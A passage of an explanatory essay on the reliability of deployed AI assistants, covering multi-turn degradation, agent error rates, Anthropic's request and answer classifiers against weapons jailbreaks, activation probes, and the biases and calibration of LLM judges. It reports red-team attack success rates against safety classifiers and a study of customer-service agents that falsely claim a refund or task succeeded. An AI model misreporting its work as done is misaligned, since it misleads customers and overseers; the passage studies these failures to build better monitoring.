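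Giving the model documents does not remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on questions that require several facts, and the average score was lower over several turns with every retrieval method it tried. The retailer's assistant retrieves the refund page and the order record, so it may be affected too.

Studies of other kinds of conversation also found that answers got worse in later turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third and then levelled off. Some of that fall may be due to harder follow-up questions rather than the length of the conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, revise programs over eight turns. Depending on the model,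 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it.

### Repeating the facts or starting again

An operator can try to repair a long conversation by repeating what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tested this on four of the six tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| One complete message | 93.0 |
| One message listing all the pieces | 90.9 |
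| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | 76.6 |

Although the final message contained everything the model needed, the model still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The remaining difference comes from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting a model's earlier answers restored part of the lost accuracy on maths problems.

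To find which answers caused conversations to fail, Li and colleagues took failed conversations, replaced one of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. In 76 of 157 failures (48%) on tasks with a pass-or-fail score, at least one replacement led to a correct final answer. Some of these conversations might have succeeded on a second try anyway, because answers vary. In a control test with one small model, however, replacing an answer raised the score by about 8 points more than only regenerating the later answers.

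Replacing every earlier answer with "Acknowledged" is a cruder remedy. It fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. It helped most when the model had to write tool calls and hurt results in coding, where the model often needs its earlier work. Li and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing which answers to replace, and knowing how recent an answer was was almost no help.

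For refunds, the retailer can do without such a rule by leaving the chat as it is and sending the decision to a fresh model call that contains only the order record, the refund page, today's date and the customer's request. This comes closest to the single-message list in the table. It works only if the software passes on everything relevant, such as the customer's statement that the parcel came late.

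### Errors in a long task

Agents can also make mistakes in a short conversation, because one request may take many steps. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to handle a complicated return, including finding the customer, choosing the order, reading the rules and booking a courier. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Checks can improve this considerably. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that a check catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps, then:

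chance of success = [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

If 1% of steps go wrong and checks repair 80% of those errors, 0.2% of steps stay wrong and about 90% of tasks succeed. These figures leave out false alarms. If each check also wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, about two in five error-free tasks will stop at least once.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error regardless of what happened before, and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. Real errors often cluster. Suppose nine tasks in ten have no errors, while in the remaining one every step fails 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of tasks succeed even without checks. An operator who expected 61% would be too pessimistic about most tasks and far too optimistic about the remaining tenth, almost all of which fail.

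Later steps can also be less reliable than early ones. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that sells database software for AI, tested 18 models and found them less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. An agent's input grows with every step it records. If reliability falls evenly from 99% at the first step to 97% at the last, about 36% of 50-step tasks succeed. Tests of the first few steps would not reveal this decline. Agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, which raises the success rate.

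An early mistake can also make later checks useless. Pandey describes an automated system that had to match a client to a record from incomplete details. It confidently chose a near-duplicate, the next step fetched that record's profile, and the following step applied the correct risk rules to the wrong profile. Every step passed its own check. The error affected only clients with similar records, and engineers took several days to notice it. In such cases, checks that normally repair 80% of errors may repair none, because each later step handles its input correctly.

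### Where in the chain to check

The retailer would face the same problem if a customer had bought two pairs of headphones, one 41 days ago and one 12 days ago. If the assistant picks the newer order by mistake, it will calculate the dates correctly but still approve the wrong refund. The best time to catch this is right after the order lookup, for example by having the assistant ask the customer which pair they mean.

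A check helps more where errors are common and later steps depend on the result. Suppose processing a product return takes ten steps. The order lookup fails 3% of the time and each of the other nine steps fails 0.2% of the time, so 95.3% of returns succeed. Adding a check that repairs 80% of lookup errors raises this to 97.6%. Leaving the lookup unchecked and adding an equally good check to each of the other nine steps raises it only to 96.7%, and takes nine checks instead of one.

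The operator could also check only the finished result. In the 50-step task with 1% errors, a final check that catches 80% of failures would stop about 32 tasks in every 100 and let about 8 wrong results through. Checks on every step would let through about 10. The final check is simpler, but someone has to redo the 32 stopped tasks or hand them to an employee. Checking each step allows an error to be fixed before the agent builds on it. Checking every ten steps is a possible compromise, since the agent then repeats at most ten steps for each error found.

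Neither arrangement is safe if the agent has already paid out the money, so the retailer also needs a check immediately before the payment. That check should use the retailer's records and the customer's original message rather than the agent's notes, which may refer to the wrong order or list a failed step as successful.

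## Does the request show whether the answer will break the rules?

A check just before payment can compare the customer's message with the assistant's answer. A filter that runs before generation has only the message and any documents the software has retrieved. How much the filter can achieve depends on how far the message determines the answer, and this varies across three kinds of request.

Some requests are plainly forbidden. If someone asks the retailer's assistant for another customer's address, or asks any assistant how to make a nerve agent, the software can refuse without waiting for the model's answer.

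Other requests, such as the headphones question, are harmless, and only the answer goes wrong.

In the remaining cases, the meaning depends on both the request and the reply. The question "Can I still return something I bought 41 days ago?" and the reply "Yes, of course" are each ordinary, but together they make a promise that breaks the refund rule. A request filter would pass the question, and a check that received only the reply could not identify what the assistant had agreed to.

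Models refuse many forbidden requests, so a forbidden request doesn't show that the answer will break the rules. To train the answer classifier HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues collected 264,059 answers to requests from harmful categories. Their whole collection contained only 144,721 unsafe answers, so at least 45% of the answers to harmful requests were safe. Some of the models that wrote the answers had weakened safety training, so the share of safe answers could be higher in a normal product.

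Harmful requests seem easier to recognise than harmful answers. On WildGuardTest, which labels both, Astroware's small request classifier had an F1 of 95.9, and its answer classifier of the same size had 71.9. On two other test sets, the gaps were 2.3 and 4.4 points. But the two classifiers perform different tasks, so a higher score on requests does not mean screening requests prevents more harm.

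### Anthropic's first pair of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) tested request and answer screening on the same attacks, using models that are now several generations old. Anthropic placed one classifier before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another after it, both trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

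To measure what each part contributed, the researchers took a random tenth of the testers' prompts and compared several set-ups.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | About 16% |
| Claude with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and the request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The request classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would have got past safety training, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. This is good evidence for screening requests when the subject is plainly forbidden. The researchers gave no figure for the answer classifier alone, so the results don't show that screening answers works less well. The answer classifier might have caught many of the attacks that the request classifier stopped first.

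This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic then built a more practical pair of classifiers to block chemical weapons information. The pair blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

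Another of the 2025 results favours checking answers. Answer classifiers did better on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training than on familiar kinds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new attack changes the request but may still produce an answer familiar to the classifier. Some of the new attacks may also have made Claude's answers worse and so easier to recognise as suspicious.

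### One classifier for both sides

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor, called an exchange classifier, that reads the answer together with the request. It first judges the request alone, so it can still block a plainly forbidden one before generation. It then scores the answer as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context. An exchange classifier trained on the refund rule would receive "Yes, of course" along with the question about 41 days.

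Paid testers again tried to get detailed answers, this time to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. The researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither had the advantage of being stricter. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation because it used a larger model to read the answers.

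The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half that of the older pair, but the difference could be chance. If the true rates were equal, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers would have needed about 1.75 million queries on each system. That figure also assumes the queries are independent, but a tester who finds a weakness will build on it.

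The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on the comparison, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

### A cheap first stage and a costlier second one

Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so running a large classifier on every one wastes most of the computing. The researchers therefore had a model about a third as large read everything and pass roughly 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. The small model's false alarms use some extra computing but do not cause refusals, so the researchers could make it very sensitive. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the system's computing, so they looked for a method that needed less.

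They used Claude's own activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

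A single unusual token can push a probe's score up, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave the most weight to the points where the probe's scores were highest. Without this weighting, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

In the production version, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the two scores, as they stand before σ converts them to probabilities:

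final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives 2, which points to harm, and the classifier gives −3, which points strongly the other way. The final score is −0.25, slightly on the harmless side. On recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone. Their scores also agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

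Anthropic ran this version as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. Out of every 100,000 queries, it would have sent about 5,500 to the larger classifier and refused 50. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% additional computation.

| System | Serious failures in testing | Computing cost compared with the older pair | Production traffic refused |
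|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three systems that read both sides had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as the older pair's, a result this good would occur only 4% to 5% of the time. That is stronger evidence than the exchange classifier's result alone, but it does not prove that reading both sides caused the improvement, because the two later systems also used newer classifier models and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found attacks that worked across the questions against the version with two classifiers, though this took much effort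 and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older pair and 0.05% for the final system, a fall of about a third. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of 87%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample and from classifiers built for chemical weapons alone.

Some users can also face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

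*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has since added that checks both the request and the answer with less computation. After each answer, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to rate the conversation's safety. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the rating uses only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, blocking every flagged answer would wrongly stop about 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 daily answers, so self-assessment is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking them.

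A classifier that receives both the request and the reply may still rely mostly on the request, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. An operator should therefore run the same matched-pair test on any joint classifier. A retailer that rents its model usually can't train a probe, because the provider doesn't expose the activations. It could still run a fast check first and a slow judge second, provided that the judge reads both the request and the reply.

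### Predicting a wrong answer before generation

False answers are harder to catch by screening requests, because a factual question usually contains nothing forbidden. Researchers have tried to predict from a model's activations whether it is about to answer wrongly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

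They gave each model thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it wrote anything. They then let it answer and marked the results. Subtracting the average activations for wrongly answered questions from the average for correctly answered ones gives a direction, w. The score for a new question with activations h is:

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

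Here m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A higher score predicts a correct answer.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained a predictor that used only the wording of the question. The table shows the range across the six models.

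| Questions | AUROC from activations | AUROC from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| School maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On familiar kinds of question, the wording predicted the outcome as well as the activations did. The activations worked better when the subject changed, but neither method worked well for maths. The predictor could also be wrong with high confidence. When Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, the predictor's score for that question was one of the highest among those the model got wrong.

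Probes trained on maths do better, but less so when the model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. As effort rose, the model went from solving 86.6% of maths problems to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76. Many current models also reason before they answer, so results from short factual replies may not apply to them.

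Two studies compared prediction before generation with detection afterwards on the same questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that would be wrong. They trained the same type of probe on the activations for the finished answer. The averages over their five small models are:

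| Test set | AUROC before generation | AUROC after generation |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short answers | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, answers that combine several facts | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The refund question also requires the model to combine several facts, so HotpotQA may be the closest comparison. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that early prediction complements later checks but doesn't replace them.

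*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested models that answered from documents, as the retailer's assistant does, on questions that mixed Hindi and English. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 before generation and 0.92 to 0.99 at the end of the answer, and the later probe scored higher in all six comparisons. These high scores call for caution because the study marked answers by their overlap with the expected words, and by that measure one of the three models answered fewer than 1% of the mixed-language questions correctly.

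The start of the model's response may help predict the outcome a little better than the request alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, though simple features of the text predicted about as well across questions. Once the full answer exists, the model's internal states may add little. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added them to a strong detector that already used information from the output, and its AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

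*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that a model's activations before the first output token can indicate that it will decline to answer or break a required format.

### What a prediction is good for

An AUROC of 0.78 is too low to justify refusing customers. Suppose 1,200 of the retailer's 100,000 daily answers are wrong, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of the right answers would catch only about 11% of the wrong ones, so the retailer would stop about 130 wrong answers and 988 right ones.

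Better probes would not remove the problem. Suppose all 1,200 errors come from 6,000 questions about late refunds, each with a 20% chance of a wrong answer. A perfect predictor would identify those 6,000 questions and have an AUROC of about 0.98, but it could not predict which 1,200 would get wrong answers, because the model has not yet sampled the tokens that determine whether each answer is wrong. Refusing all 6,000 would prevent every error but also block 4,800 correct answers.

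The same prediction is much more useful for deciding which requests need extra work. The retailer could have a slow judge check only those 6,000 answers, or fetch more documents for those requests before the model replies. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose a model for each problem, and on one set of maths problems this approach matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

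### A fairer comparison

Screening can catch requests that are plainly forbidden. In Anthropic's 2025 test, a request classifier stopped most attacks before Claude wrote anything, but at a setting that refused far too many ordinary users. A request also often shows which answers deserve a closer check. Saving money on generation is a weaker reason to screen, since a filter that blocks 200 of 100,000 requests cuts that cost by only about 0.2%.

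Checking the answer can catch errors that depend on the model's random draws and replies whose meaning depends on the question. In the headphones customer's case, the argument for checking the answer is stronger than the argument for screening the request. Anthropic's successor system also supports checking answers in part, because it continued checking after the request had passed. But it still screened the request, and the results don't show how much each check contributes.

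An operator could test this by running three classifiers in shadow mode on the same live traffic: one for requests, one for answers and one for both together. Each would have the same computing budget and a threshold that wrongly flags the same share of acceptable exchanges, say 0.1%. People who could not see the classifiers' results would label a random sample of all the traffic and a weighted sample of the flagged exchanges. The operator would then compare recall separately for forbidden requests, harmless requests with bad answers, and exchanges that make sense only as a whole. About 390 confirmed violations of each kind would be enough to distinguish 50% recall from 60% with reasonable confidence.

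## Are automatic judges accurate enough?

People can label a few hundred violations for one experiment, but the retailer can't have staff read 100,000 answers a day. It would use a judge model to check most of them. The retailer's view of its assistant would then depend on how often the judge is wrong, and whether it tends to be too lenient or too strict.

### Setting up a judge and testing it

A judge model's prompt specifies what the model must decide. In a simple example from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a question and a response, and must return a verdict of safe or unsafe, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

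The retailer needs a narrower question, such as "Does this answer promise or grant a refund on an order more than 30 days old?" The prompt would include the customer's message, the assistant's answer and the order date. It should also settle borderline cases, for example by counting "you should see the money soon" as a promise but not "I'll ask a colleague about an exception."

Asking the judge to reason before it gives a verdict can help. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points when it compared chatbot answers, but made no significant difference for the other four judges.

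Engineers then compare the judge's verdicts with human labels that they did not use to write the prompt. Suppose the retailer's test set holds 100 violations and 1,000 acceptable answers, and the judge flags 90 of the violations and 20 of the acceptable answers. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. With a test set of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 94% for recall and 1.3% to 3.1% for the false positive rate.

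The judge's precision on this test is 82% (90 of 110 flags), but only because the engineers included far more violations than live traffic contains. The share of answers on which the judge agrees with people can mislead too. If 0.5% of live answers are violations, this judge will agree with people 98% of the time, while a judge that never flags anything will agree 99.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

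κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reports a violation. Kappa is 0 for the judge that never flags anything and 0.30 for the retailer's judge.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three public sets of paired answers. On one set, MT-Bench, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that alone would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which may explain much of the difference.

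A judge's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer was objectively correct. The retailer therefore has to test a judge on answers from its own assistant.

### What sways a judge

Judges react to features of an answer that are unrelated to the criterion. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

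| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for formatting might be reasonable because it can make an answer easier to read, but four of the five judges favored it more than two human readers did. Those judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while the two people, who read 30 of the pairs, chose it 57% of the time on average.

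Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, including the same five, and found almost no effect of length. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They used ordinary pairs of answers, not padded copies, so both results can be true if judges ignore ordinary differences in length but reward padding. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of answers about images were more vulnerable to length than to position.

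When a judge compares two answers, such as those from an old and a new version of the retailer's assistant, their order can affect its verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had one of the highest repeatability scores, 0.992 out of 1, because it favoured the same position every time. Engineers can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

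Judges may also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. A strong model might choose its own answer because that answer is better, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and the study kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair. Judges showed 31.5% less bias on average when they compared accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately. The method relies on those two models' scores to decide which answers are equal, though it agreed with human experts on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

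Even the stated purpose of the evaluation can change the verdict. Gupta and colleagues gave three open-weight judges the same responses several times, changing only a short statement about how the scores would be used. In one group of 150 subtly harmful responses, DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, flagged 33.1% when the prompt mentioned no consequences. It flagged 26.0% when the prompt included a warning that low scores would lead to retraining, and 30.8% when the warning was of permanent shutdown.

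The largest fall, to 23.3%, came when the judge was told that high safety scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. The researchers had expected that statement to make judges stricter. A keyword search of the judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so an engineer reading it would probably not have noticed the effect.

The effect varied. On similar responses from another collection, the same statement about wide deployment raised DeepSeek-R1-32B's rate from 34.9% to 37.2%. This judge also sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 0.6, so chance may explain part of each change. An operator can easily avoid the problem by leaving the consequences out of the judge's prompt.

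### Agents that wrongly report success

Confident wording causes a more serious error when an agent can take actions. The retailer's assistant might write "your refund is on its way" when the payment system has no record of a refund. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those.

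Advani tested whether five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell false successes from real ones. Advani also trained a small detector on the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message. When each flagged the most suspicious 5% of its cases, the detector caught 51% of the false successes and the best judge caught 6%.

That comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage. False successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set, so a perfect detector could have caught about 71% of them by flagging 5% of cases. They made up nearly half of the judge's set, so a perfect judge flagging 5% of cases could have caught only about 11%. AUROC measures how well the scores separate false successes from real ones, regardless of how common false successes are, and guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the best judge. The detector was still clearly better,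 but not by the factor of eight that the first comparison suggests.

The judges appeared to take confident language as evidence that the task was complete. Three of them scored failed conversations 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted failure. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

The detector works less well on a new business because it learns the vocabulary of the one it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business. The retailer can use ordinary code to check whether a refund was paid, so it needs neither a judge nor a detector for that.

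### Most of the alarms are false

Rare violations would be a problem even for a judge without these biases. Suppose 0.5% of the retailer's 100,000 daily answers wrongly grant a refund, and the judge has the 90% recall and 2% false positive rate from the test above.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Acceptable answer | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
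| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Of the judge's 2,440 flags, 450 are correct, a precision of about 18%. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 199 acceptable answers for every violation, so even a small false positive rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. For half of its flags to be correct, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.45%.

If the judge could block answers, it would block 1,990 acceptable answers a day along with 450 violations. Staff reviewing its flags would read more than four acceptable answers for each violation.

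The same judge can still show whether violations are becoming more common. If the violation rate doubles to 1%, the judge will flag about 2,880 answers a day instead of 2,440. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 50, so an increase of 440 is easy to see. The number of false alarms stays roughly constant, so the increase comes from the extra violations.

Because of the judge's false alarms, the retailer needs a larger sample. To detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, it needs about 8,000 answers with this judge, compared with about 1,600 with a perfect scorer. Both figures assume a 5% chance of reporting an increase when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

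The judge's error rates must also stay the same. If its false positive rate rises from 2% to 2.44%, perhaps because the assistant has started to write longer answers, the number of flags will rise by about 440 even if the assistant breaks the rule no more often.

A judge's errors sometimes partly cancel out, which makes the judge much better for estimating a rate than for deciding about one product. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used a judge to decide whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue and compared its decisions with 201 human labels. The judge made 24 mistakes, but 16 were in one direction and 8 in the other, so its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. For toys, it was wrong on about 22% of items, but its rate was off by only 1.3 points.

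The retailer's judge produces 1,990 false alarms but misses only 50 violations, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. Its flagged rate of 2.44% is almost five times the true rate.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the retailer knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can calculate the true rate from the judge's results. It needs the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, the share of acceptable answers that the judge correctly passes. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, so here it is 98%.

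The flagged answers consist of the violations that the judge catches and the acceptable answers that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They count correct answers instead of violations, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their formula.

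true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0044 / 0.88, which is 0.5%.

The estimated rate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the retailer assumes 97.8% instead of 98%, the formula gives 0.0024 / 0.878, or about 0.27%, a little more than half the true rate. At 97.5%, it gives a negative rate. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate much less, to 0.56%.

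With 1,000 acceptable answers, the retailer's test can't distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 97.8%, because the interval runs from 96.9% to 98.7%. To estimate the true rate to within 0.1 percentage points, staff would have to label about 96,000 acceptable answers. Ravikumar also had too few labels when checking recommendations against a film catalogue. Only three of the labelled recommendations were missing from it, and the formula gave impossible negative rates for three of the four models.

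The correction works better when neither outcome is rare. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width could be useful to someone measuring a model's accuracy on an exam, but not to a retailer measuring a rate near 0.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

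Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The judge scores all the answers, and staff label a small random sample of them. The retailer then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's overall rate.

Suppose staff label 2,000 answers and find 10 violations, while the judge flags 49 of the same 2,000. The judge overstates the rate by 39 in 2,000, or 1.95 percentage points. Subtracting that from the judge's overall rate of 2.44% gives an estimated true rate of 0.49%.

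But the staff's labels alone already give an estimate of 0.5%, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. A weighted version of the method, called PPI++, can allow for a poor judge:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. Engineers choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval, and for the retailer that λ is about 0.18. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate, in percentage points, with 2,000 human labels and 100,000 judged answers. The last column shows the results for the same judge if 20% of answers were violations.

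| Method | True rate 0.5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.28 | 0.84 |

When violations are common, using the judge roughly halves the uncertainty. Doing the same without it would take about four times as many human labels. When violations are rare, the first two corrections are worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ is better by less than a tenth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found prediction-powered inference more precise than the correction formula in simulations, and proved that this holds for large samples.

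### Reusing one calibration for two models

Human labels are expensive, so an operator that changes its model might want to reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on the old model's answers. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. That condition fails when the two models write differently and formatting, padding and confident wording affect the judge's verdicts.

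*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting judges' results with a shared calibration can reverse the ranking of two models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. After correction with one shared calibration, the results from two different judges showed Gemma 33 and 22 points behind Qwen. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so an engineer relying on either result would have confidently chosen the worse model.

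One of the judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. A judge that guesses scores 0. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error in the calibration.

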